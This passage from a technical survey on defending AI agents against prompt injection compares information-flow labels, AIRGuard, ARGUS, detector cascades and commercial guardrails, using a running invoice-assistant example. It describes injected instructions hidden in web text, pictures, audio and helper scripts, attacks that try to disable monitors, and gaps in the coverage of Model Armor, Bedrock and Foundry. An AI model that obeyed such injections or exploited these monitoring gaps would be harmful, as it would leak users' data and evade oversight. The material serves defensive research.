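| Tool permissions | 18 of 18 | 0 of 15 |

(These counts follow from the published rates and the size of each group.) Li wrote the 18 extra attacks to exercise the permission rules. They were requests such as a call to a forbidden tool, which a rule forbidding that tool will block. The first row is therefore the better guide to how PRISM handles content, and there it wrongly flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless cases. This is partly because the scanner treats text with a very high pattern score as malicious without review by the language model, even when the text is only quoting an attack in training material.

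### Labels that follow the data

A layer that records where content came from can protect the invoice assistant without recognising the attack at all. The technique is called information-flow control. Software attaches a label to each piece of data when it arrives, and anything made from several pieces gets the label of the least trusted one:

label(result) = lowest label among the inputs

For the invoice request, the labels could look like this:

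| Item | Who supplied it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken request to email Priya | User | Trusted |
| Priya's address | Company directory | Trusted |
| Invoice in the screenshot | Supplier | Untrusted |
| Text on the web page | Website | Untrusted |
| Picture on the web page | Website | Untrusted |
| Recording on the web page | Website | Untrusted |

The company then adds a rule that an email's recipient must come from a trusted source, though the body may contain untrusted data. Suppose the request to email a stranger appears on the page three times, as text, as writing inside the picture and as speech in the recording. The model may extract the same address from all three. Each copy keeps the label "untrusted" because it came from the page, so the rule blocks the email every time. The rule doesn't need a transcript, caption or image detector, so speech recognition errors don't affect it.

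The due date also comes from the page, but it goes into the body of the email to Priya, so the email can be sent. The screenshot is a less obvious case because the user shared it. But the supplier wrote the invoice it shows, so an instruction in the invoice shouldn't have the user's authority.

The model reads the trusted request and the untrusted page together, though, so strictly speaking everything it writes afterwards depends on both. If the software applied the labelling formula literally, Priya's address would become untrusted as soon as the model copied it into a tool call, and the rule would block the email the user wanted.

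CaMeL, an earlier system that several of these papers use as a comparison, avoids this by splitting the work. One model plans from the user's request, another handles the untrusted content, and an interpreter tracks where every value came from. The plan for the invoice would be to open the page, extract a date and email it to Priya. The page could then supply only the date. But to use CaMeL, a company has to rebuild its agent around the interpreter.

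A simpler solution is to compare the finished tool call with what the user permitted. If the recipient's address matches the directory entry for the person the user named, the layer allows the email, even though the model wrote it after reading the page.

A second kind of label records whether data is secret. Microsoft Research's FIDES, which Munirathinam describes, attaches both trust and secrecy labels. The trust label keeps the supplier's page from determining who receives the email, and the secrecy label would keep a password out of it even if the recipient were Priya.

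### Tags that only the model reads

Labels protect an agent only if software acts on them. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that relies largely on the model, rather than software, to act on them. It wraps user messages and tool results in tags that show their source, and adds instructions to treat tagged content as untrusted. Company rules, such as "this app must not send emails", go into the same context. Developers can use the framework without a second model or a new architecture.

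Neelou and colleagues don't measure how well this works, but tests of similar measures are discouraging. When Kashyap and colleagues put tool results between tags and told GPT-5.1 to distrust them, it resisted 2.7% of attacks, the same as with no defence. An instruction to ignore commands in tool results raised this to 3.6%. Of the four models they tried, GPT-5.1 followed injected instructions most often, so tags might help more with a model that already resists them.

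Two parts of A2AS work regardless of how the model responds to an instruction. Behaviour certificates list the tools and files that an agent may use, and the program enforces those limits in code. A certificate that allowed only reading would prevent the agent from sending any email, wherever the instruction came from. Integrity hashes, short codes computed from a message's content and origin, let software detect changes to the message. They don't protect against a page that contained the hostile sentence from the start, because its hash would be valid.

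### Least privilege, one action at a time

AIRGuard keeps the decision outside the model. It applies the old security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its current task needs. Ordinary permissions are usually fixed in advance, which suits agents badly, because an assistant that may send email at all may send it to anyone. AIRGuard instead checks each action against a grant of authority for the task. The grant for the invoice request might contain:

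- issuer: the user
- subject: this assistant, in this session
- scope: the supplier's website and Priya's address
- lifetime: until the task ends
- allowed capabilities: read web pages and send email
- default for anything else: ask

A web page or tool result can't grant authority. A single step may have narrower authority than the task, but never wider.

Before each tool call runs, AIRGuard identifies the call's capability, target, expected effect and the resource that most directly prompted it. For the email to the stranger, these are "send email", the stranger's address, "discloses an invoice" and "supplier's page". The capability is on the list but the target is outside the scope, so AIRGuard doesn't simply allow the call. It can ask the user, inspect the action further, run it in an isolated environment or block it. It also keeps a history so it can stop a sequence such as reading a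 password and then contacting an outside server.

AIRGuard also estimates the risk of sensitive actions. This estimate can make the response stricter but can't authorise an otherwise unauthorised action. An email to a recipient outside the scope therefore remains unauthorised, even if a web page makes it sound harmless.

Qin and colleagues tested whether AIRGuard needs to enforce its policy or whether putting the policy in the model's prompt is enough. One version only added the policy to the prompt, while the other let the guard intervene before each action. The table gives the results for an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini on the DTAP-150 benchmark, along with those for two competing defences. Weng and colleagues' evidence checker tests whether trustworthy evidence supports each decision. MELON re-runs the agent on a masked version of its input and compares the tool calls.

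| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 86% |
| AIRGuard policy in the prompt only | 17% | 86% |
| Full AIRGuard | 4% | 75% |
| Evidence checker | 7% | 60% |
| MELON | 5% | 52% |

The last column shows UPR, the paper's term for the share of harmless tasks the agent completed. The test had 100 malicious tasks, so the drop from 22% to 17% could easily be chance, but the drop to 4% is too large to be chance. Most of the reduction came from enforcement outside the model.

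AIRGuard also lowered the task completion rate by 11 points. That figure is rough because there were only 50 harmless tasks, but the drop was between 12 and 18 points for the other three models on the same benchmark. With GPT-5.4-mini, a separate language model rated 6% of the harmless tasks as clearly refused or misjudged by AIRGuard. The other failures were presumably less direct, such as an agent that couldn't open a file it needed.

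The tradeoff between security and task completion was much better on a second benchmark, AgentTrap. Attack success against GPT-5.3-codex fell from 63.7% to 9.9% with no loss of completed tasks, and no model's task completion fell by more than four points. AgentTrap hides its attacks in add-on skills and helper files, while DTAP-150 covers work in finance, law, telecoms and other fields, where a coarse grant of authority probably gets in the way more often.

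In one AgentTrap case, an agent was working on a presentation with a helper script that would secretly have added a note to the slides. The grant covered reading and writing files but not running programs, so AIRGuard blocked the script without having to identify it as malicious. The block stopped the attack, but the agent then reported that it couldn't complete the task, and the user didn't get the presentation.

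AIRGuard still depends partly on judging risk correctly. Across the two GPT models, 17 AgentTrap attacks succeeded, and in 11 of them AIRGuard did not detect the risk at the decisive step.

AIRGuard can respond by prompting the user for approval, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts approved the dangerous command, so a layer should prompt users rarely. It could also use its labels to make prompts more informative, such as "Send this invoice to an address that came from the supplier's website?" instead of "Allow email?"

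### Holding the action in the operating system

AIRGuard has to receive every tool call before the call runs. Qin and colleagues note that some agent frameworks hide actions inside tool servers or run generated code where AIRGuard can't intercept it. The operating system doesn't have this gap for programs on the same computer. Each time a program opens a file, contacts a server or starts another program, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

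Kashyap and colleagues built their defence, ARGUS, at this level, on Linux. (Weng's evidence checker is also called ARGUS, but the two are unrelated.) A company can attach it to an existing agent without changing the agent's code. It works as follows:

1. ARGUS captures the user's request from a channel that outside content can't reach, such as the command line or the keyboard. A language model lists the files and servers that the request names, and what the user wants done with each. ARGUS discards any target, and any right beyond reading, that the request's own words don't support.
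2. Most operations go ahead at once, including reading files and writing in the agent's working folder. Four kinds have to pass a check first: sending data over the network, changing files elsewhere, deleting files that existed before the session, and interfering with programs outside the agent.
3. If a program opens a password file or another sensitive file, ARGUS labels the program as tainted. The label spreads to files it writes and programs it starts. From then on, even a normally permitted server counts as unapproved unless the user named it.
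4. When a checked operation has no matching permission, the kernel pauses the program. ARGUS compares names and file locations, and if that doesn't settle the matter, a language model judges whether the operation fits the request. It has to approve with a confidence of at least 0.7.
5. If the answer is no, ARGUS ends only the program that made the attempt. The agent receives an error and can try another way. After ten such interventions, ARGUS ends the session.

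The third step applies to any file, so if the company had listed a recording of a confidential meeting as sensitive, the recording would carry its label just as a text file would.

The team tested ARGUS with four agent models. They ran each attack five times and counted it as successful if it worked even once.

| Agent model | Attack success without ARGUS | With ARGUS | False alarm rate | Tasks completed with ARGUS |
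|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 97.6% |

ARGUS lowered task completion by at most 1.6 points on any model, far less than AIRGuard did on DTAP-150. Stopping one program and letting the agent try again evidently preserves most of the work, even with GLM-5.2, where false alarms were common. But attacks succeeded much more often against ARGUS than against AIRGuard. The benchmarks differ, so these comparisons aren't direct.

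The GPT-5.1 result probably overstates ARGUS's benefit slightly. The 97.3% attack success rate without ARGUS fits 108 of 111 attacks, while the 38.9% rate with it fits 49 of 126. The extra 15 are probably the attacks that try to switch off the monitor, which make sense only when there is one, and none of them disabled it. Over the other 111 attacks, the success rate with ARGUS could be as high as 44%.

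ARGUS did best against attacks that ran commands or stole credentials, stopping at least 73% of them with every model. It did worst against injections in web pages, local files and search results, the kind that threatens the invoice assistant. It stopped between 20% and 47% of these with every model except Opus 4.7, which rarely fell for them anyway. The system calls in these attacks, such as reading a file or contacting a website, also occur constantly in legitimate work. Whether a call is right still depends on who wanted it, so ARGUS has to fall back on a language model's judgement.

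On GPT-5.1, CaMeL stopped 69 of 126 attacks (54.8%) and ARGUS stopped 77 (61.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in completed tasks is much larger, 77.0% for CaMeL and 98.2% for ARGUS.

### What still gets through

If a supplier's page showed the wrong due date, the assistant could copy it into the email to Priya without violating any label or permission. Kim and colleagues call this malicious data injection and list it separately from prompt injection, because the attacker supplies a false value instead of an instruction. A false bank account number on an invoice would do more damage. Neelou and colleagues suggest requiring a person to confirm such values. Kashyap and colleagues state that ARGUS's guarantees do not cover harm done entirely through permitted operations, such as wrong content in a file that the user asked the agent to edit.

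How much a layer can restrict also depends on where it sits. ARGUS checks which server a program contacts. If the invoice assistant sends all its email through the company's mail server, its messages to Priya and to the stranger both go to that server, so ARGUS probably couldn't tell them apart. AIRGuard could, because the recipient appears in the tool call. To protect both email and generated code, a company would need to check both tool calls and network connections.

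These rules also don't check whether content is harmful. If a user asks for something that the model's safety training forbids, the request comes from the most trusted source. Resistance to injections doesn't help here either. Anthropic reports that, in agent tests without its products' extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The layer therefore needs detectors for harmful text, pictures and sound.

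Rules can also be wrong or out of date. Li says that lists of permitted tools, protected files and trusted sites need regular review, and Neelou and colleagues warn that a badly written certificate or policy creates a false sense of security. They also describe a "multimodal coverage gap" in A2AS. Its instructions and policies are designed for text, and some attacks in other modalities could bypass them. A rule based on labels avoids that gap only if the labels are correct.

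Mistakes in labelling can be costly. Kashyap and colleagues included 15 attacks in which the hostile instruction was part of the user's own task, as it might be if someone pasted in an email without reading it. ARGUS treats the task as trusted, and with GPT-5.1 it stopped one of the 15. (The other three models resisted all of them, and they also tended to refuse such requests without help.)

Speech is easier to mislabel than typed text. A keyboard usually has one person at it, but the invoice assistant's microphone also picks up colleagues, phone calls and any video that is playing. If the layer labels everything from the microphone as the user's request, any voice it picks up has the user's authority. To label speech correctly, the layer would need a detector that identifies who is talking.

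## What does a single layer cost in false alarms, delay and shared failures?

A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would outperform most of the guards described so far. It could still raise too many false alarms to be practical, because real attacks are rare and the detector may check a single agent run dozens of times.

### Rare attacks

Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless requests, which is 999. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags are right, or about 9%. In general,

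precision = a d / (a d + (1 − a) f)

where a is the share of requests that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate.

Catching more attacks would hardly improve precision. Even if the detector caught every attack, only 9.1% of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

Whether 9% precision is tolerable depends on what the layer does after it flags a request. If it blocks automatically, 999 harmless requests in every 100,000 fail. If it asks a person, they must find 95 attacks among 1,094 alerts and will probably stop looking closely. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts.

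### Long runs

An agent gives the detector many chances to be wrong. If each check has a false alarm rate f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run with n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a harmless run goes through 50 independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance that it gets interrupted is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, it would be 18%.

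Errors are rarely independent, though. An agent that runs the same harmless script ten times will probably trigger ten false alarms or none, so false alarms are concentrated in fewer runs. In the extreme case where all 50 checks in a run give the same result, false alarms would interrupt only 1% of runs.

Anthropic's auto mode limits the harm from false alarms partly by checking fewer actions. It skips the detector for tools that only read and for edits inside the project folder, which a developer can review later. A block also doesn't end the run. The detector returns its reason to the agent, which can try another way, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those blocks were false alarms.

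### One threshold, several false alarm rates

Even a smaller offset than the one D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini found for pictures can make a shared threshold unreliable. Suppose an operator tests a detector on text and sets it to flag any score above 2.33. Scores for each kind of input follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but on average pictures score a little higher than text and speech a little lower.

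| Input | Average harmless score | Average harmful score | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0 | 4 | 1% | 95% |
| Pictures | 1 | 5 | 9% | 99.6% |
| Speech | −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.2% | 88% |

This detector separates harmful from harmless inputs equally well in all three rows. Thresholds of 2.33 for text, 3.33 for pictures and 1.83 for speech would give 1% false alarms and 95% detection for all three. Gaps as wide as the one in the table occur in practice. In the Omni-UBench tests, GuardReasoner-Omni flagged 1% of harmless texts but 37% of harmless speech with text.

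*PGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026) describes a guard that reads the protected model's internal states. The guard has separate thresholds for text alone and text with images, and for requests and replies, and each trained version needs its own set. But separate thresholds can't make up for a guard being worse at telling harmful content from safe content. On Qwen3.5-9B, PGuard's average F1 was 0.836 for text requests and 0.741 for multimodal ones, although the two averages come from different tests.

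To set a threshold for speech, a company needs many harmless recordings from its own traffic. If the detector's actual false alarm rate is 1%, a test on 1,000 recordings would produce about ten false alarms, but chance alone could put the measured rate anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with the same relative accuracy takes 10,000 recordings. The company also needs harmful recordings, which are much harder to collect, to measure how many attacks the new threshold misses. It has to repeat these measurements whenever it changes the detector or, if the detector is a probe, the protected model.

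The same goes for any rule that refers unsure cases to a person. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested ResponseGuard, a small guard for text and images. Its average confidence was 0.895 on text and 0.835 on images. When it decided only the half of cases it was most confident about, it got 4.1% of the text cases and 8.4% of the image cases wrong.

### How long a verdict takes

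A language model produces one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model, so a guard that writes out its reasoning is much slower than one that needs a single pass. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) reports times for two guards on Nvidia A40 graphics processors. The paper's own guard took 1.57 seconds to check a tool call and write 78 tokens, while Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds to write three. The Safety Sentry guard averaged about 20 milliseconds a token. At that speed, GuardReasoner-Omni's average answer, which Zhenhao Zhu and colleagues report as 177 tokens, would take about 3.6 seconds.

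Writing out its reasoning may not make a guard much more accurate. Na trained ResponseGuard on the same examples as GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier reasoning guard for text and pictures, but left out the written reasoning. ResponseGuard was about 150 times faster. It scored slightly higher on assistants' replies (an average F1 of 77.3 against 76.6) and lower on users' requests (75.9 against 78.7), mostly because of the image tests. The two guards have different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. When Na had GuardReasoner-VL write its reasoning again, the verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. I think this second result is weak evidence, since sound reasoning should also lead to the same verdict twice.

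Probes are faster still because they reuse computation the protected model already does. Verma and colleagues report 0.04 seconds for their U-Score method, against 4.85 seconds for DuoGuard, the next fastest guard, and 87.25 seconds for Llama Guard 3. They tested on one Nvidia L40 GPU, using harmful AdvBench requests in English, Spanish, French, Telugu and base64, but no images or speech.

These look like times for the whole collection of 520 requests, since dividing Llama Guard 3's time by 520 gives 0.17 seconds, close to the 0.15 that Chen, Hu and Wang measured for one tool call. DuoGuard would then need about 9 milliseconds per request and the probe less than 0.1. No user would notice the difference, so the probe's advantage over DuoGuard is mainly a smaller computing bill. The probe's 0.04 seconds excludes the protected model's own pass, which adds no computation only if the company was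 going to run that model anyway.

### Checking a reply as the model writes it

Most assistants show a reply while the model is still producing it. A layer that checks only the finished reply must either hold everything back until the end or let the user read harmful text first. *SentGuard* (2026) presents a guard that checks one sentence-like chunk at a time, and gives formulas for the total time under three arrangements. For a reply of N tokens in M chunks, with a model that writes v tokens a second and a check that takes D seconds, they are:

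- one check at the end: N/v + D
- a pause for a check after every chunk: N/v + M D
- a check on each chunk while the model writes the next: N/v + (M − 1) × max(0, D − N/(Mv)) + D

The average reply in *SentGuard* has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. The table gives the total time in seconds, assuming the model writes 50 tokens a second. It also includes a slower guard that needs 2 seconds.

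| Time per check | One check at the end | Pause after every chunk | Check during the next chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 milliseconds | 3.24 | 3.78 | 3.24 |
| 2 seconds | 5.20 | 35.20 | 32.20 |

Checking in parallel adds almost no delay as long as a check takes less time than the model needs to write a chunk, which is 0.2 seconds here. A guard that writes out its reasoning is too slow for this. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a ratio, the guard's delay divided by the model's time per token. If the ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token reaches the user. A 36-millisecond guard has a ratio of 1.8 at this speed, so it is too slow to check every token but easily fast enough to check chunks of ten.

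PGuard can score every token because it runs no second model. It added 0.82% to 2.26% to the total time of Qwen3.5-122B. Its arithmetic takes little compute, but badly timed coordination with the serving software could stall all the requests the processor is handling together. The developers therefore designed PGuard around that software. It can also report a score every few tokens instead of at every token.

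Repeated checks also raise more false alarms. At a low threshold, Na's guard stopped 95.0% of harmful answers as they streamed but interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. By the formula for long runs, sixteen independent checks, each with a false alarm rate of 2.1%, would interrupt about the same share of harmless answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduce false alarms from a probe for Anthropic's models by training it on scores averaged over 16 tokens and using a running average when the model is in service, so one odd word is unlikely to block a reply.

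Live speech leaves less room for error than text, because software can delete text from a screen but can't take back a sentence the listener has already heard. The layer therefore has to hold back each stretch of sound until it has checked it. Once the assistant is talking, the layer has some time to do this, since ten tokens take about three seconds to say and the model can write them in a fraction of that time.

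The difficulty comes at the start, when the user hears nothing until the model has written the first chunk and the layer has checked it. At the speeds in the table, and ignoring the time to generate the sound, that takes 0.24 seconds with the fast guard and 2.2 seconds with the slow one, which is long enough for a caller to wonder whether the line has dropped. A shorter first chunk would reduce the wait but give the detector less text to check. These streaming tests all used written replies, so they don't measure how well a guard works on generated speech.

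### Sending doubtful cases to a second check

A company can put a fast detector in front of a slow guard, so that the guard checks only the requests the detector flags. In the example with 100,000 requests, the detector would send 1,094 to the guard. If the guard confirms 95% of the real attacks and clears 95% of the false alarms, about 90 attacks and 50 false alarms remain flagged. Precision rises from 9% to 64% and the guard reads only about 1% of the traffic, but five more attacks get through.

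Cunningham and colleagues built such a system for Claude. A probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those, the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. They tested it for a month on real traffic without acting on its decisions. The table compares the system with earlier versions.

| System | Computing cost | Queries refused |
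|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Some of those refusals may have been correct, so false alarms affected at most 0.05% of queries. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

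A general-purpose layer is unlikely to achieve a rate that low, because this system looks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. There is weaker evidence that this system is also harder to beat. Hired testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system in the first row. At the older system's rate, testers would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time.

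Google has had similar results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a probe backed by a language model missed fewer harmful cases than the language model alone, while calling the language model less than 10% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the pair did better overall than Flash alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much. The pair can outperform the larger model because the probe is sometimes right where that model is wrong.

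A second stage can also add false alarms. *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) describes a video guard that runs a fast probe first, then a slower reasoning stage only if the probe's confidence is below 0.9. On an Nvidia B200, the probe takes 0.04 seconds and the reasoning stage takes 5.02. The average time was 1.76 seconds, which implies that about a third of the videos reached the reasoning stage. Adding that stage raised average accuracy over seven categories from 73.1% to 76.7%, but it also raised false alarms on safe videos from 12.4% to 20.5%.

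Auto mode's second stage has the opposite effect, probably because it receives only what the first stage flagged. It can clear false alarms but not create them. However, it raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. SafeLens's second stage receives uncertain cases of both kinds, "safe" and "unsafe", so it can change a correct "safe" to "unsafe". Sending it more videos didn't help much. On Nahin and colleagues' validation set, accuracy was highest at a confidence threshold of 0.6, with about a quarter of the delay.

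### Execute, ask or refuse

When an action is neither clearly fine nor clearly harmful, a layer can ask the user. Safety Sentry, the guard that Chen, Hu and Wang built, chooses between three decisions for each tool call: execute, ask and refuse. It gives each a probability. If "refuse" is at least as likely as each of the others, the guard refuses. Otherwise it computes

q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

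and lets the action run if q reaches a threshold that the operator sets. Suppose it gives the email to Priya 0.60 for execute, 0.30 for ask and 0.10 for refuse. Then q is 0.67, so the email goes out at a threshold of 0.50, while at 0.68 the guard asks first. Lowering the threshold makes the agent more independent but can never turn a refusal into permission.

On 1,436 test steps, Safety Sentry asked about 5.05% of the actions it should have run, ran 4.96% of those it should have asked about, and refused 92.68% of those it should have refused. For Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate general model in the comparison, the same three rates were 13.52%, 14.75% and 82.11%. Safety Sentry had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same rubric as the test, while the general models only had a prompt.

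The best threshold was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for a support-ticket system. One guard can serve all three, but the operator has to tune the threshold for each. Chen and colleagues also tested an email service that they had left out of training, and the rate of unnecessary questions rose from 5.05% on the familiar services to 16.49% on the new one. If the errors were independent, a harmless ten-step run would have a 40% chance of at least one unnecessary question on the familiar services and an 84% chance on the email service.

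Asking users for approval does little good if they approve by habit. Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. This may be because plans need correcting more often. Still, a security layer might get more careful answers by asking once about a plan than ten times about its steps.

### When two detectors miss the same attack

A company could add a second detector and block whatever either one flags. An attack then gets through only if both miss it. If each misses a share m of attacks and the correlation between their misses is r, then

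share missed by both = m² + r m (1 − m)

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, the pair misses 1% when their errors are independent (r = 0) and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. When their errors coincide (r = 1), the pair misses 10%, so the second detector adds nothing. But correlation lowers the combined false alarm rate. If each detector has a 1% rate, the pair has a rate of about 2% when their errors are independent and 1% when they coincide.

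A poor second check adds little protection, even if its misses are independent of the first check's. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. The correlation between the two sets of misses works out at about 0.09, so they were nearly independent. But the testers missed so many commands that adding their judgment would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

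Detectors tend to miss the same inputs when they share training data, a base model or the same view of the input. OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni are both built on Qwen2.5-Omni, so both may miss a sound that the base model can't make out. Na suspects a similar cause for ResponseGuard's and the reasoning guard's errors on images, because both rely on a vision encoder that stayed fixed during safety training.

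A second detector helps most when it works from different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, two outside classifiers' scores correlated more with each other than a probe's scores did with an outside classifier's. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers. Auto mode's two detectors get a similar benefit because they read different material, one checking tool results and the other checking actions.

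### One policy, one log and one point of failure

A single layer makes it easier to apply the same rule everywhere. A ban on sending invoices outside the company would cover a typed request, a photographed invoice and a spoken instruction, and an administrator could correct it in one place. With a single log, an investigator can trace an incident from the user's recording to the screenshot, the web page and the tool call without matching records from four products.

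Because all the agents share one layer, an overly broad exception or a blind spot in a shared detector affects every one of them. Outages do too. A layer that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, and the company has to decide in advance whether its agents stop working during an outage or continue unchecked.

Most of the benefits come from sharing a policy and log rather than a detector. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how Gusto combines several checks. Gusto routes its agents' tool traffic through a proxy that guards tools and inspects prompts, and gives the agents narrow permissions before auto mode checks anything. Chen and colleagues likewise intend Safety Sentry to be one layer among several.

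Extra detectors don't help with an outage or a bad rule in the shared policy, so a few limits should be enforced outside the layer. For example, the company's mail server could block the invoice assistant's account from emailing outside addresses, which would work even while the layer was down.

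## Which inputs and actions do deployed products cover?

Many current protection products check text and several check images, but few check speech. Google and OpenAI state that their services don't inspect audio. Microsoft excludes audio models, and Amazon, Meta, Mistral and Cisco document only text, or text and images. Meanwhile, companies keep releasing voice products. Microsoft, for example, made voice agents generally available in Foundry in November 2026 (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*).

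Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sell guardrails with their AI platforms. Microsoft's are part of Foundry. AWS's Bedrock Guardrails has six safeguards, including content filters and lists of banned words (AWS, *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*). Google's Model Armor screens prompts and responses for AI systems on Google's cloud or any other (Google Cloud, *Model Armor overview*). OpenAI offers a free classifier that returns scores, but developers have to do any blocking themselves (OpenAI, *Moderation*).

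Companies can also run an open guard model themselves. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA hosts and documents, has 12 billion parameters. The much smaller Shieldstral entered public preview in August, according to Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026). Cisco says AI Defense, its security platform for AI applications and agents, inspects prompts, responses and traffic over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

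"Not listed" in the table means that the provider documents other inputs but doesn't mention this one.

| Product | Documentation as of | Text | Images | Audio | Video | Tool calls | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry guardrails | June 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Not listed | Preview, some tools | Preview, some tools |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not listed | No | With extra code or a gateway | With extra code or a gateway |
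| Google Model Armor | October 2026 | Yes | One at a time | No | No | Some Google MCP servers | Some Google MCP servers |
| OpenAI moderation | August 2026 | Yes | 6 of 13 categories | No | Not listed | Arguments only | Yes |
| Llama Guard 4 | Version 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Code abuse only | Not listed |
| Shieldstral 1.0 | August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
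| Cisco AI Defense | May 2026 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Over MCP | Over MCP |

Support for images varies a lot. OpenAI's classifier scores pictures for violence, self-harm and sexual content, but its categories for hate, harassment and illicit advice work only on text. A picture sent without text scores 0 in those categories whatever it shows, which a developer could easily mistake for a clean result.

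Bedrock Guardrails checks images for hate and insults. However, AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* notes that it evaluates only the first 100 words in an image, and a full invoice often has more. Text and images also share one filter strength within each category, so a company whose images cause more false alarms than its text would apparently need a separate guardrail for each.

Coverage also depends on location. AWS's image filters were generally available in Frankfurt in July but only in preview in London, where they didn't check for prompt attacks (AWS's term for jailbreaks and prompt injections). Google screens images only in its US and EU multi-regions.

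### The invoice request in Model Armor

Google documents Model Armor's limits in enough detail to follow the invoice request through it.

Model Armor can't check the user's speech directly. If the assistant has a speech recogniser, Model Armor can screen the transcript, but it will miss anything lost in transcription. It can also screen the screenshot if the file is a JPEG, PNG or BMP of no more than 4 MB. It doesn't support requests that combine text and an image, so the developer has to submit the transcript and the screenshot separately. Neither check would catch a risk that arises only from the combination, like the rooftop photograph with "I want to fly".

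If the user had attached the invoice as a PDF, Model Armor would read the text but skip any images, and a scanned paper invoice is often just an image inside a PDF.

The assistant then calls a tool to open the supplier's page. Google Cloud's *Model Armor supported products* lists the Google Cloud MCP servers for which customers can screen tool calls and results. With any other browser tool, the developer would have to pass the text to Model Armor. Its URL filter could then flag a malicious address and its injection filter could scan the returned page, but a recording on the page would go unchecked.

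The email is the biggest problem because Model Armor checks each prompt and response separately and keeps no history. When it checks the email, it no longer has the user's request to write to Priya, so it would probably treat the same message to a stranger the same way. If the body contained a bank account number, the sensitive-data filter might block both emails, including the one the user wanted.

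Model Armor can screen a model's written reply before a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. If the model produces audio directly, Model Armor has no text to check unless another component transcribes the audio.

Model Armor also leaves the blocking to the application that calls it. When a developer sends a picture to a region without image screening, the service reports a failure. An application that checks only for flagged content would treat that picture as safe.

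### Tool checks come with conditions

Microsoft's tool checks work only with tools that support them. *Intervention points* listed eight supported tools in April 2026, including SharePoint, Bing and browser automation, but not MCP servers in general. An administrator can switch on the checks for an agent that uses other tools, but they have no effect on those tools. Microsoft also warns that an agent's guardrail completely replaces its model's guardrail, so assigning a looser guardrail to the agent removes the model's stricter one.

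When Foundry blocks a tool call, the agent stops until the user sends another message. A false alarm is therefore more disruptive than in Claude Code's auto mode, where the agent can try another way. Each check adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds, so the five checks in the invoice request would add roughly 250 to 500 milliseconds.

AWS acknowledges a similar gap in Bedrock Guardrails, which checks what enters and leaves the model but not what the agent sends to its tools. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* gives developers sample code that adds checks on the user's input, each tool call before it runs, and each tool result.

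The sample code reads only text, so it would not check a screenshot returned by a tool, or any tool parameter that is a list instead of a single piece of text. It also checks tool results against the guardrail's rules for outputs. AWS's example configuration for the image filter turns the prompt attack filter on for inputs and off for outputs. A developer who copied both examples would therefore have no prompt attack filter on web pages returned by a tool, where the invoice assistant needs it most.

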